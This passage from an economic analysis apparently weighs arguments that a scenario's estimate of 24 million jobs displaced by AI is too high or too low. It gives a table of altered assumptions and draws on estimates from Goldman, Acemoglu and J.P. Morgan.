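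People who think 24 million is too high mostly object to different parts of the calculation than people who think it is too low. Each example below changes one assumption in the scenario's formula.

| Argument | Assumption in dispute | Example | Jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt AI slowly, or computing runs short | $2.4 trillion of yearly spending | $1 trillion | 10 million |
| AI does parts of jobs | Half of spending replaces labour | One quarter | 12 million |
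| New work appears | None, since the figure is gross | No change | 24 million, with a smaller net loss |
| AI becomes capable of whole jobs | Half of spending replaces labour | Three-quarters | 36 million |
| AI gets cheaper | AI costs half as much as an employee | One quarter as much | 48 million |
| AI replaces low-paid office workers abroad | Each employee costs $100,000 | A tenth of replacement spending goes on $20,000 jobs | 34 million |

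The best argument for a lower figure is that the scenario may assume too much spending on AI. Goldman calculates that AI users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year for cloud and software companies to earn the profits that investors seem to expect, Zhao reports. Even if businesses spent all of that, it would be less than half of what the scenario assumes. Goldman also finds that only 23% of American workplaces use AI in any of their regular work. Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, expects regulated industries to be especially slow to adopt AI because companies there still need access to data and government clearance. American regulators, for example, take at least 12 to 24 months to approve an AI diagnostic tool, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank.

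The computing shortage leads to the same objection, since companies can't buy capacity that doesn't exist. In April the bank noted that share prices for the big chipmakers implied falling sales within a few years, which was hard to reconcile with the exponential growth that mass displacement would require. Capital spending has risen a lot since then, which weakens this argument.

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that automating about 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. That is 0.46% a year, less than a quarter of the rate in the two-thirds version. But Acemoglu relied on experiments with early chatbots, and models can now do much longer pieces of work.

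That progress is the main reason to think the figure could be too low. A chart from J.P. Morgan Asset Management shows the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability doubling about every seven months over six years. The pace since 2024 has been much faster. Even at the slower pace, a three-hour limit would grow to about 28 working weeks in five years. Most of the tests are in software, where an AI system that could work alone for that long would be a substitute for many employees rather than a tool for them.

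Prices are already falling enough to matter in programming. 卜 writes in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝* that Goldman found, in its June report, that coding agents cost much less than human developers, while other occupations still faced more obstacles. Goldman expects cheaper computing to make more kinds of jobs worth automating. The 48 million in the table is based on the assumption that total spending stays the same when the price halves.

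The scenario's wage assumption could understate displacement more than any of this. Many call-centre agents and data clerks in India and the Philippines do standard work that their clients already outsource, so a client can switch to software without reorganising its own staff. If AI companies could do a year of this work for $10,000, half the cost of a $20,000 worker, spending $120 billion of the $1.2 trillion on it would displace 12 million workers. The remaining $1.08 trillion would displace another 21.6 million at the scenario's usual rate. The IMF's low figure for India doesn't show that these jobs are safe, because it reflects how few Indians have office jobs.
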